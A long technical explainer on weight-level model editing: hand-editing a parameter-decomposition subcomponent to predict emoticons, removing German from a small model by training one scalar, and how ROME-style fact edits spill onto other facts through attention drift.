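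To turn these amounts into probabilities, suppose also that the "o" row has length one, that nothing after the edit changes the residual stream, and that "o" starts with a probability of 0.01% in both places. The logit for "o" then rises by 12 at the emoticon, which multiplies its odds by about 163,000. The table also includes a false response, a colon that doesn't open an emoticon but has a read activation of −1. The table leaves out the effect of removing the old write vector.

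| $\alpha$ (invented figures) | Emoticon (−4) | False response (−1) | List (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.07% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 3.9% | 0.005% |

The read direction fixes the ratio between the pushes at different positions, and $\alpha$ scales them all. Doubling $\alpha$ from 3 to 6 barely raises the probability of "o" at the emoticon, where it is already nearly certain, but makes "o" about 19 times as likely at the false response. The best $\alpha$ is therefore about the smallest that makes "o" nearly certain in the target contexts. A read direction with weaker false responses allows a larger $\alpha$ for the same harm.

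### The measures and the LoRA baselines

Bushnaq and colleagues measure success as the average probability of "o" on tokens where 2359 is active. For off-target effects, they use two averages of the KL divergence:

- The surrounding measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of each token where 2359 is causally important. They compute it on 50 examples that they kept out of the training data.
- The global measure covers tokens from the whole dataset on which 2359 is not causally important.

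In the window around an emoticon, tokens before the emoticon can change only if 2359 also responds to them, because no information flows backwards. Tokens after the emoticon can also change because layer 3's attention carries the altered vector forward.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example contains one token on which 2359 is causally important and the 20 tokens on either side. The training loss has two parts, in outline

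$$\mathcal{L} = -\log Q_0(\text{o}) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq 0} D_{\text{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$$

where position 0 is the token in the middle, $P_i$ is the original model's prediction at position $i$, and $Q_i$ is the edited model's. The first part rewards predicting "o" after the middle token. The second penalises any change to the predictions at the other 40 positions, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

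Bushnaq and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for the hand edit and $\lambda$ for the LoRAs, and plotted success against each off-target measure. They state the outcome as a ranking:

| LoRA training data | Surrounding measure | Global measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

Goodfire calls the hand edit's off-target effects "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning, while acknowledging that a performance gap remains.

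### Why ten examples were too few

The hand edit is a rank-one change to the matrix, so a LoRA on the same matrix could have reproduced it exactly. The LoRA's weaker global result with ten examples must therefore be due to what it could learn from those examples, not to a limit on the edits it can make.

Ten examples contain 410 tokens, while a read direction in this matrix has 3,072 numbers. If the 410 inputs are linearly independent, a read direction can be found that gives any desired response to each of them, and the training text leaves 2,662 dimensions unconstrained. Ten short passages around emoticons may contain no clock times, web addresses or Python, in which case nothing in training prevents the LoRA from responding to them. The full 947 examples contain 38,827 tokens, far more than the 3,072 numbers in the read direction.

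The read direction of 2359 came from a decomposition trained on general text, with a penalty on every position where a subcomponent mattered. This probably explains why the hand edit did better on the global measure than the LoRA with ten examples. The LoRA's penalty covers only text near emoticons, which is also the text used in the surrounding measure. In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues treat the LoRA penalty as equivalent to both off-target measures, but the ten-example LoRA had different results on the two, so they are not interchangeable.

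### The subcomponent defines its own target

The weakest part of the experiment is its definition of an emoticon. Both the success measure and the off-target measures depend on 2359 to determine where an "o" belongs, so they can't reveal cases where 2359 is wrong.

Suppose a sample of text contains 100 emoticon openings, and 2359 is active and causally important on 60 of them and on 15 colons that don't open an emoticon. An edited model gives "o" a probability of 90% at all 75 positions and is unchanged elsewhere. By the experiment's measures, the edit has a success of 90% and an off-target effect of zero. Measured against emoticons marked by hand, the average probability of "o" would be about 54% over the 100 openings, and the edit would have wrongly changed the prediction at 15 other colons.

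Both kinds of error improve the edit's scores. An "o" after one of the 15 wrong colons raises the success measure. The 40 missed emoticons count as off-target tokens, where the ideal result is an unchanged prediction. A better edit that also put an "o" after those 40 would get a worse global score.

There are six emoticon subcomponents, and each might cover only some emoticons or some kinds of text, so 2359 may miss some cases. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many emoticons it misses, so the experiment doesn't establish Goodfire's description of the result as a model that "predicts all emoticons as shocked faces". The global measure does detect one kind of error, a response at a position where 2359 has some activation but no causal importance.

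The LoRAs learned the same definition of an emoticon, including its mistakes, because their training examples are the places where subcomponent 2359 is important. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training could find a better definition. Selecting examples this way did supply 947 labelled examples without any manual labelling, so the best edit in the experiment also depended on the decomposition. An editor who already has a suitable subcomponent could use it the same way to collect training data for a LoRA.

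An independent test would have been easy to run. A text search for strings such as ":)" and "XD" finds most emoticons in a dataset, though someone would have to remove accidental matches. Training one LoRA on those examples and scoring every edit against them would have shown how many emoticons 2359 misses and how many other colons it wrongly affects.

### The layer after the edit

The new write vector passes through layer 3 before it reaches the unembedding, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this causes some of the side effects. The model uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so $\hat{o}$ also represents an "o" in the text. Layer 3 may therefore respond to the colon partly as if it were an "o", and its attention can carry that response to later tokens. The model also rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so a large addition in one direction shrinks the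 rest of the colon's vector.

In a twelve-layer model of the same width, Oskin measured how much of a written direction remains when it reaches the unembedding. A direction written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its strength, and one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The last layer broke this trend because it uses up content in the directions of output tokens instead of passing it on. The emoticon edit comes late in the model, which should help it keep its strength, but the only layer after it is the last one. If the four-layer model behaves similarly, part of $\alpha$ compensates for what layer 3 absorbs.

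Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a write direction that still points strongly towards "o" but disturbs layer 3 as little as possible. Layer 3 has 3,472 subcomponents in use, far more than the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so a direction that avoids all of them probably doesn't exist. But only about 92 of them are causally important at a typical position. An editor could choose a direction at right angles to the read directions of those 92 and still have at least 676 dimensions to work with. Most of the push towards "o" would survive unless the "o" row lies mostly along the excluded directions. However, subcomponents that were unimportant before the edit may respond to the new vector.

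Vigouroux and Sharkey avoided much of this problem in the "np" and "pd" swap by reusing write directions that the model already had. They scaled each borrowed direction by the ratio of the two subcomponents' read activations. If one subcomponent has activation $a_1$ on its own phrase and the other has $a_2$ on its phrase, the first gets the new write direction

$$u_1' = \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,u_2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad a_1 u_1' = a_2 u_2$$

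The first subcomponent now adds exactly what the second would have added on its own phrase. The ratio sets the strength without any tuning, and it also supplies the minus sign if the two activations have opposite signs. Later layers receive a vector they already handle in normal use. An emoticon edit could similarly reuse the vector added by a subcomponent that helps the model predict "o" elsewhere, if one exists.

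Another drawback of writing along the "o" row is that, even if nothing followed the edit, it would change the logit of every other token in proportion to how far that token's row points along $\hat{o}$. Tokens with similar rows, perhaps a capital "O" or an "o" with a space before it, therefore get higher logits too. The least-squares edit for single neurons corrects for such overlaps as far as the number of dimensions allows, and an editor could use the same correction here.

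### A favourable example

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal with nothing else, so the result is little evidence of how often suitable subcomponents exist. Adding the unembedding vector was the first editing technique they tried, so other techniques may work better when there is a suitable subcomponent to edit.

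In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to use VPD on the same model for a less favourable task, deleting 34 facts about geography and the wider world. They added a training objective that rewarded subcomponents whose removal suppressed one fact without harming other behaviour, and tried six settings for each fact. None of the 204 combinations worked, even on the facts used in training. Weak edits left the fact intact, and stronger ones damaged related facts or general text.

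Deleting a fact is harder than redirecting a prediction, because an editor has to find every piece that stores the fact. The emoticon edit needed only one piece that was active in the right places and could leave the other five alone. A failed deletion therefore doesn't prove that a rewrite would fail. But Proud and Fram also found that different facts sometimes led to the same subcomponents, which limits rewriting too, because an edit that depends on a subcomponent shared by two facts can't apply to only one of them. They fitted the decomposition only once, so another run might have separated some of these facts.

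In larger models, the read side looks even less promising. Cao and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of VPD subcomponents by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The average overlap was 1% in GPT-2 small, 18% in Qwen-3-8B and 44% in Gemma-2-2B. With an average overlap of 44%, few subcomponents are likely to be specific to something as rare as an emoticon. The caveats about their other tests of VPD also apply to these figures.

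### When a hand edit might be worth making

Bushnaq and colleagues still see promise when correctly labelled data for a LoRA is hard to get, or when the edit should be "somewhat interpretable".

The ten-example result gives the first some support. With so little data, training produced an edit that worked near emoticons but did more damage across the dataset than the hand edit did. However, emoticons are a poor test of real scarcity because a text search can find thousands of them. A better test would be a behaviour that people can recognise in a subcomponent's examples but can't easily search for, such as sarcasm. The editor would also need a decomposition of the model, which takes far more compute than training a small LoRA and so makes most sense if many edits can share it.

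Interpretability lets an editor check which tokens the edit will affect before making it, by looking through the texts in which 2359 is active, including the false responses. The new output is also easy to describe, because the edit pushes the model towards one token. A trained LoRA has no such description of its read directions, so the editor has to find its side effects by testing.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose combining the two methods by training a low-rank addition whose read or write directions must be those of chosen subcomponents. For emoticons, an editor could fix the read direction of subcomponent 2359 and train only the 768 numbers of a new write direction, with a penalty for changes elsewhere. Training could then find a write direction that suits layer 3 without learning where emoticons occur, and ten examples might be enough.

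## Removing German by changing one number

The emoticon edit gave a subcomponent a new write direction. In June 2026 Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the VPD paper, published a follow-up on the same 67-million-parameter model. The edit in the follow-up keeps both of a subcomponent's directions and changes only how strongly it acts. Bushnaq wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English, and picked German because it seemed to be the model's best foreign language.

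For a subcomponent $u v^\top$ of a matrix $W$, the edit is

$$W' = W + (m - 1)\,u v^\top$$

where $m$ is the only number that training can change. At $m = 1$ the model stays as it was, and at $m = 0$ the subcomponent is gone. Values above 1 strengthen it. Negative values invert it, so that it pushes against the predictions it used to support. (VPD's own training tries only values between 0 and 1.) No value of $m$ changes what the subcomponent reads or which way it writes, so the edit can't add a computation that the model lacks. In exchange, there is very little to learn, and a few tokens of German might be enough to learn it.

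### The training objective

Bushnaq measured the model's ability in each language by its loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}277$, or about 10.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is the chance level. In outline, training minimised

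$$\mathcal{L} = -\min(\ell_{\text{German}},\ 10.83) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{English}}$$

The first part rewards a higher German loss up to chance, and the second penalises changes to the model's predictions on English. The reward is capped because loss has no upper limit. A confidently wrong model can have a much higher loss than one that guesses, so without a cap, training could keep raising the German loss while making the English predictions worse. A loss of 10.83 therefore doesn't prove that the edited model is guessing evenly. It might be predicting English words after German ones with some confidence.

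The goal was to reduce the model's prediction of German to chance while raising its English loss by less than 0.1 nats, which corresponds to cutting the typical probability of the correct English token by about a tenth. The training text in both languages came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The amount of German ranged from 2 to 2,048 tokens, the amount of English was unlimited, and each setting had nine runs with different German passages. Bushnaq tested English on the Pile, the model's own training data, so the test would detect an edit that protected only parliamentary English.

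### From sixteen subcomponents to one

Bushnaq first ranked the subcomponents by their apparent relevance to German and trained a separate $m$ for each of the top 16. Eleven of them are in layer 3, the last layer. With little German text, this edit reduced performance on German to chance while harming performance on English less than a rank-1 LoRA did. As the amount of German text grew, the LoRA matched and then outperformed this edit.

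Of the 16 subcomponents, thirteen had labels describing foreign or non-English text in general, and another had a label naming German together with Swedish and Finnish. Only one had a label naming German alone. That subcomponent is part of the value matrix of layer 3's attention. To improve the result, Bushnaq ran the experiment again with this subcomponent's $m$ as the only trainable number.

The value matrix determines what attention takes from each token it looks at. For a single attention head (the model has six per layer), the subcomponent's contribution at position $t$ is

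$$m \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\,(v \cdot x_s)\,u$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $x_s$ is the activation there. The output matrix then carries the result into the residual stream. The edit's condition therefore depends on the tokens being attended to, and a prediction changes only if its position attends to something that looks German to the subcomponent. Changing $m$ doesn't affect $A_{ts}$, which comes from the separate query and key matrices. Nor can the change spread to other positions, because no attention layer follows. The emoticon edit, one layer earlier, had no such protection.

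Changing the single number needed only about four German tokens to reduce performance on German to chance within the limit on English damage. LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 4 on all 24 matrices, which train about 55,000 and 221,000 numbers respectively, both needed 32 tokens.

These counts leave out the German that Bushnaq used for tuning. For each method and amount of training text, Bushnaq used a separate set of parliamentary text to choose the learning rate and the weight of the English penalty, picking the setting that damaged German most while keeping damage to English within a limit. All the methods were tuned this way, so the comparison between them still holds, but the whole procedure needs more than four tokens of German.

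### Inverting and amplifying

The runs with one subcomponent either made $m$ negative or made it very large. Both changes brought performance on German close to chance, but making $m$ negative did less damage elsewhere.

The original model had learned to predict German about as well as it could, so $m = 1$ should be close to the best value for German, and the loss rises in both directions from there. With so little text, small chance differences in the sample could decide which direction a run takes, which likely explains the split.

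Performance on German fell to chance at a negative $m$ rather than at zero, presumably because other subcomponents still help with German after this one is removed. Inverting it counteracts them. Amplifying it initially pushes in a direction that is usually right for German text, so it does harm only when the push is large enough to outweigh everything else, which takes a bigger change to the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that inversion needs $m = -5$ and amplification needs $m = 31$. The weights then change by 6 and 30 times the original subcomponent, respectively, so if an English passage slightly activates the subcomponent, amplification disturbs it five times as much as inversion does.

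### A penalty that forgot the other languages

The most informative part of the experiment was a mistake. Bushnaq told the AI agent running the experiments to preserve English, instead of everything except German. The agent collected only English text, so nothing in the training protected French, Spanish or Italian. Bushnaq noticed the mistake only much later.

All the edits in the table below had this penalty. The results come from runs with 2,048 German tokens.

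| Edit | Numbers trained | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, inverted | 1 | Largely spared | Damaged |
| 16 subcomponents | 16 | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
| Rank-1 LoRA, layer 3 value matrix | 1,536 | Heavily damaged | Heavily damaged |
| Rank-1 LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
| Rank-4 LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | Damaged, less than at rank 1 | Damaged, less than at rank 1 |

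The rank-1 LoRAs on all matrices also did heavy damage to Pile English in some runs, even though they did well on the parliamentary English they had trained on. Bushnaq had no explanation for the rank-4 LoRAs' smaller side effects. Both the 16-subcomponent edit and the rank-1 LoRA preserved performance on computer code, although the penalty didn't include any code. This makes some sense for the subcomponents, since code may not count as foreign text. For the LoRA, Bushnaq guessed that the original model sometimes gives code a little probability after English text, so penalizing changed predictions also protects code.

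The LoRA on the value matrix is the most useful comparison because, as in the emoticon experiment, it could have learned exactly the same edit. It needed fewer German tokens than the LoRAs on all 24 matrices, though more than the single number, but it still damaged all three other languages, so choosing the right matrix was not enough. The objective gives the same score to a read direction that responds to German and one that responds to anything that isn't English, and there are probably many more of the second kind. Training the single number couldn't switch to one of those, because the subcomponent's read direction was fixed in advance.

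The 16-subcomponent edit shows that fixed directions help only if they are the right ones. Most of its read directions responded to foreign text in general, which caused the damage. A person improved the edit by reading the subcomponents' labels and dropping 15 of them. Bushnaq briefly tried an automatic alternative, a penalty on moving any $m$ away from 1, which encourages training to change few subcomponents. It seemed to work, but Bushnaq didn't follow it up.

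The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LoRAs. Bushnaq describes the switch to one subcomponent as a response to the damage in other languages. Another possible response was to add French, Spanish and Italian to the LoRA's penalty, but this wasn't tried. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen subcomponent protects against an incomplete penalty, but it doesn't show that a LoRA with a complete penalty would do worse.

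### Why Italian suffered

If the subcomponent had responded only to German, inverting it should not have affected Italian. Bushnaq doubted the label and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate. Claude found that the subcomponent didn't respond only to German, and Bushnaq's own brief look at texts that activate it suggested the same.

The labelling procedure can easily produce such an error. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 random examples of each subcomponent in use, with 20 tokens of context on either side, and asked for an eight-word label. If one in 20 of the places where a subcomponent matters were Italian, a sample of 30 would contain no Italian about 21% of the time. Even if the sample did include Italian, such a short label might not mention it.

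An editor can check the label before making the edit by running the unedited model on a few pages of each language and recording the subcomponent's activation. This would probably have revealed the problem with Italian.

### The German text already spent

The figure of four tokens leaves out a much larger amount of German. The decomposition was trained on the Pile, and Bushnaq concedes that using it here is, in a sense, cheating. Training took 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, or about 13.1 billion tokens in total. If only one in a thousand of those were German, the decomposition would have processed 13 million German tokens. The label also used thirty examples of 41 tokens each, and those 1,230 tokens alone are far more than the 32 that the LoRAs needed.

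So one further edit takes four tokens, but only after someone has decomposed and labelled the model. As with the emoticon edit, that earlier work makes sense only if many edits share it.

The same objection applies, less obviously, to the result for French and Spanish. More German text would not have helped the LoRAs there, since they still did damage with 2,048 tokens. Nothing in their training data indicated that French and German should be treated differently, because it had only German to damage and English to protect. The decomposition had a chance to learn the difference from general text.

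### Whether a sparse autoencoder would do as well

A reader of Bushnaq's post asked whether the result was specific to parameter decomposition. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It too learns from large amounts of general text, and people label its features in much the same way. Bushnaq replied that the test would be hard to set up, because SAE features are directions in the activations, not pieces of the weights. A LoRA could take one of its two directions from a feature, but the other would remain free, so the edit would be much less restricted. A constant steering vector would act on English as well as German.

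Other researchers use an edit that avoids both problems. They remove a feature's direction from the activation while the model runs:

$$x' = x - (\hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction with length one. The amount removed depends on $x$, so this is a conditional edit. Applying the same subtraction to the output of a weight matrix gives $W' = W - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^\top W)$, a rank-one change to the weights that needs no training at all. It would be one candidate for the missing comparison.

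Results from larger models suggest that SAE features can be about as selective. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for German features in Llama 3.1 8B using only 100 German sentences and matching sequences of random tokens. They kept the features that were active in every German sentence and discarded any that were also active in every random sequence, which typically left fewer than five per language. Removing the top two in a layer raised the loss on German with negligible effects on English, Portuguese, Polish and Chinese. As with Bushnaq's single number, the selection had no criterion for sparing other languages. But they didn't include French, Spanish or Italian in this test, and they didn't try to raise the loss on German to chance level, which would make side effects harder to avoid.

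SAE features can also be shared between languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ranked features by how much more active they were in one language than in nine others. Removing the top two French features from Gemma 2 2B hurt French most, but it also hurt Spanish in some layers. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, a problem much like the one with Italian. The features respond to context as well as to particular words. When a French noun followed Spanish text, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the French feature became less active.

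Removing features in many layers at once may be riskier. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), suppressing one language's features in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B may disrupt a reasoning task in other languages too. The same experiments suggest that features that affect the model's loss on a language don't reliably affect its performance on tasks in that language. Bushnaq measured only loss, so this caution also applies to the German edit.

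None of these SAE experiments included a parameter decomposition. A direct comparison would require training SAEs on the 67-million-parameter model, applying the same limit on damage to English, and including French, Spanish and Italian among the test languages.

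## Changing one fact about a name without changing the others

The German edit had to affect only one language. An edit to a fact has to make a finer distinction, because many of the contexts it should leave unchanged contain the same name as the contexts it should change. Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. The edit should change the model's answers about where the tower is, but not its answers about the tower's colour or architect, or about the Louvre.

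Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris), and the edit replaces the object. Much of this work builds on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP. It calculates the read and write directions from the fact, without decomposing the model.

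### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to make the edit. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) could complete correctly and ran each prompt in three ways. In the clean run, the model gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability fell to 8.5%. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden activation to its value from the clean run. If the probability recovers, that activation must carry information the model needs for the fact.

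Activations just before the prediction mattered, as expected, but so did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as the final piece of "Space Needle". Restoring a single activation there raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs over ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

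Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject as the model finishes reading its name. Attention in later layers then brings the relevant property to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. But *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites later research in which the layers identified by causal tracing were a poor predictor of where an edit works best.

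### The key, the value and the update

ROME treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. A key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations going into $W$, and the value is the output $Wk$. To get a key for the Eiffel Tower, the editor runs the name $s$ after about 50 short random texts $x_j$ and averages the neuron activations at its last token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

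The average keeps what the name contributes and removes much of what the preceding text contributes, so that the edit will work wherever the name appears.

Gradient descent then finds the new value. The editor replaces the MLP's output at the name's last token with a free vector $z$, leaves all the weights alone, and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(\text{New York} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

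Here $p$ is the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in" and $p'$ is "Eiffel Tower is a". The first term makes "New York" likely as the location. The second, weighted by $\omega$, discourages changes to the kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. The objective has no term for the tower's colour, height or architect. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

The last step is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ with $\hat W k_* = v_*$ that changes the rest of the memory as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. If $W$ is the best least-squares fit to them, it satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Minimising $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ under the new constraint, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

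$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves the update:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The read direction is $C^{-1}k_*$ and the write direction is $\Lambda$. No one has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$, the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), from a sample of Wikipedia text. Applying the new matrix to any key $k$ shows how much of the edit it receives:

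$$\hat W k = Wk + m(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad m(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $m(k)$ is the edit's condition. It equals 1 at $k_*$ and should be close to 0 for every other subject. (The condition runs over all of the layer's neurons, though an editor could restrict it to neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word.)

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false facts. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new object became more likely than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. They also tested prompts about other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre when that object is Paris. The old object was more likely than the new one in 78.9% of these prompts after the edit, compared with 83.0% before. When they instead fine-tuned one layer on the new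 fact, the old object was more likely in only 10.3%. By these tests ROME was effective and selective, but none of them covered other facts about the edited subject.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and outputs have only two numbers each. The first number in a key is common to all landmarks, and the second varies between them. In an output, the first number pushes the model towards "Paris" and the second towards "New York". Let

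$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ when half the landmarks have the key $(2, 1)$ and half have $(2, -1)$. Using an average instead of a sum doesn't change the update, because the scale of $C$ cancels out.

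The unedited matrix turns $k_*$ into $(3, 0)$, so the edit must add $(-3, 3)$. The read direction $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.5, 1)$, and its dot product with $k_*$ is 2. The new matrix is therefore

$$\hat W = W + \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5 \\ 0.75 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt (invented figures) | Key | Output before | Share of the edit, $m$ | Output after |
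|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower is located in" | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) |
| "The colour of the Eiffel Tower is" | (2, 0.8) | (2.8, 0) | 0.9 | (0.1, 2.7) |
| "The Louvre is located in" | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |

The covariance term $C$ keeps the edit from affecting the Louvre. The two landmarks' keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so with the identity matrix in place of $C$, the Louvre would receive 60% of the edit. Dividing by the covariance discounts the number that all landmarks' keys share, so only the difference between the two keys matters.

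But the same term does little to protect the tower's colour from the edit. The colour prompt has nearly the same key as the location prompt, so it receives 90% of the edit. The keys differ only because the words "The colour of the" come before the name. If both prompts begin with the name, their keys are identical, because no information flows back from the relation to the name. In the diffusion models that *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines, attention runs in both directions, and the relation reaches the name's activations in the first layer.

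ROME therefore has a problem similar to the colon's. An edit at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" can't treat two questions differently when they come after the name, because the activation there depends only on the text up to that token.

An editor could intervene at a later token, whose activation can reflect both the name and the relation. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at other tokens, the edits generalized poorly to paraphrases, affected other subjects, or both.

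However, the edit can apply to a prompt about the tower's colour without changing the answer. A real MLP output has thousands of numbers and can hold many properties of the tower at once. If the edit replaces only the location, and later attention picks out the colour when the prompt is about colour, the model can still answer correctly. It takes experiments to find out how often this happens.

### What happens to the subject's other facts

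Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested this with 1,683 facts, making one edit at a time. Besides ROME, they tested two of its descendants. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts in one batch and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new facts' keys and $R$ holds the changes their outputs need, MEMIT adds to each layer

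$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top (C + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

This is a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the old memory, where ROME meets the new fact exactly. With only one new fact, $K_1$ is a single key $k$, and

$$k^\top (C + kk^\top)^{-1} = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{1 + k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

so within each layer the read direction is the same as ROME's. PMET changes how the editor finds the new value. It optimises separate adjustments to the attention and MLP outputs, then writes only the MLP's part into the weights.

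Wang and colleagues used the standard tests and added two whose prompts contain the edited name. The first prompts the model for another fact about the same subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour after an edit that places the tower in New York. They used GPT-4 to remove prompts whose answers should change with the edit, as a person's birthplace might when the edit changes their citizenship. The second test puts the edited sentence before a prompt about a different subject: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

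The figures below are for GPT-J. The first two rows give the percentage of prompts on which the new object is more likely than the true one. The other rows give the percentage on which the true object is more likely.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 20.86 | 99.88 | 99.64 | 99.40 |
| Paraphrase | 17.70 | 99.58 | 95.47 | 92.67 |
| Different subject | 82.43 | 80.26 | 81.42 | 81.49 |
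| Different subject, after the edited sentence | 61.99 | 30.42 | 38.00 | 39.79 |
| Other fact about the edited subject | 79.73 | 11.94 | 25.78 | 27.68 |

Wang and colleagues report two different figures for some results. For different subjects after ROME, they also give 79.45%, which doesn't change the conclusion. For MEMIT on other facts about the subject, they give both 25.78% and 17.44%. The MEMIT results that include 17.44% are identical to their results for Llama 3 8B, so 25.78% is probably the correct figure for GPT-J.

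On either set of figures, the score for different subjects hardly changes, while the score for other facts about the same subject drops sharply. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% on prompts about these other facts, and the true answer 3.3%. For example, it tended to output "New York" as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. Someone who ran only the standard off-target test, which uses different subjects, would have missed nearly all of this damage.

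The damage occurs in more than one model, and also with methods that don't calculate an update from a key. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 92.66% to 29.38% with ROME. On GPT-J, a method that keeps edits in a side memory scored 25.24%, and one that trains a separate network to produce the weight changes scored 24.46%.

### Attention to the edited name

To find where the wrong answers come from, Wang and colleagues ran the original and edited GPT-J on the prompts that begin with the edited sentence. They replaced the original's MLP or attention outputs over six neighbouring layers with those of the edited model, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The whole edit lowers this probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as expected. Copying only attention outputs, from later layers at the prompt's last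 token, lowered it by up to 3.74 points.

The more the edit changed how attention heads distribute the last token's attention, the more probable the edited object became. The correlation was 0.49 on prompts that begin with the edited sentence and 0.62 on other facts about the subject. It was generally stronger when calculated from the head in each layer whose attention to the subject's last token changed most than from the total change across heads. Some later heads attend so much to the edited name that they leave too little attention for the rest of the prompt, including the words that specify which fact is wanted. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift.

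A correlation could arise without attention causing the errors, so they also ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the edited object fell by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other, and the right answer became more likely on both. Restoring only the attention from the prompt's last token to the last token of the edited name worked about as well. These results are strong evidence that the drift causes much of the failure, since the edited MLP weights were still in place.

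Drift probably comes from the way ROME finds $v_*$. The objective rewards any vector that makes "New York" likely. Such a vector could represent the new location and affect the output only when the question is about location, or it could also attract attention whatever the question. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated 100 edits on GPT-2 XL while preventing the optimiser from using attention weights. The new object then reached a probability above 95% in only about half the cases.

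| Edits on GPT-2 XL | Method | Edit succeeds | True answer ahead for a different subject, after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | ROME | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Easy half | ROME, attention blocked | 100.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard half | ROME | 98.4% | 9.0% |
| Hard half | ROME, attention blocked | 71.4% | 37.7% |

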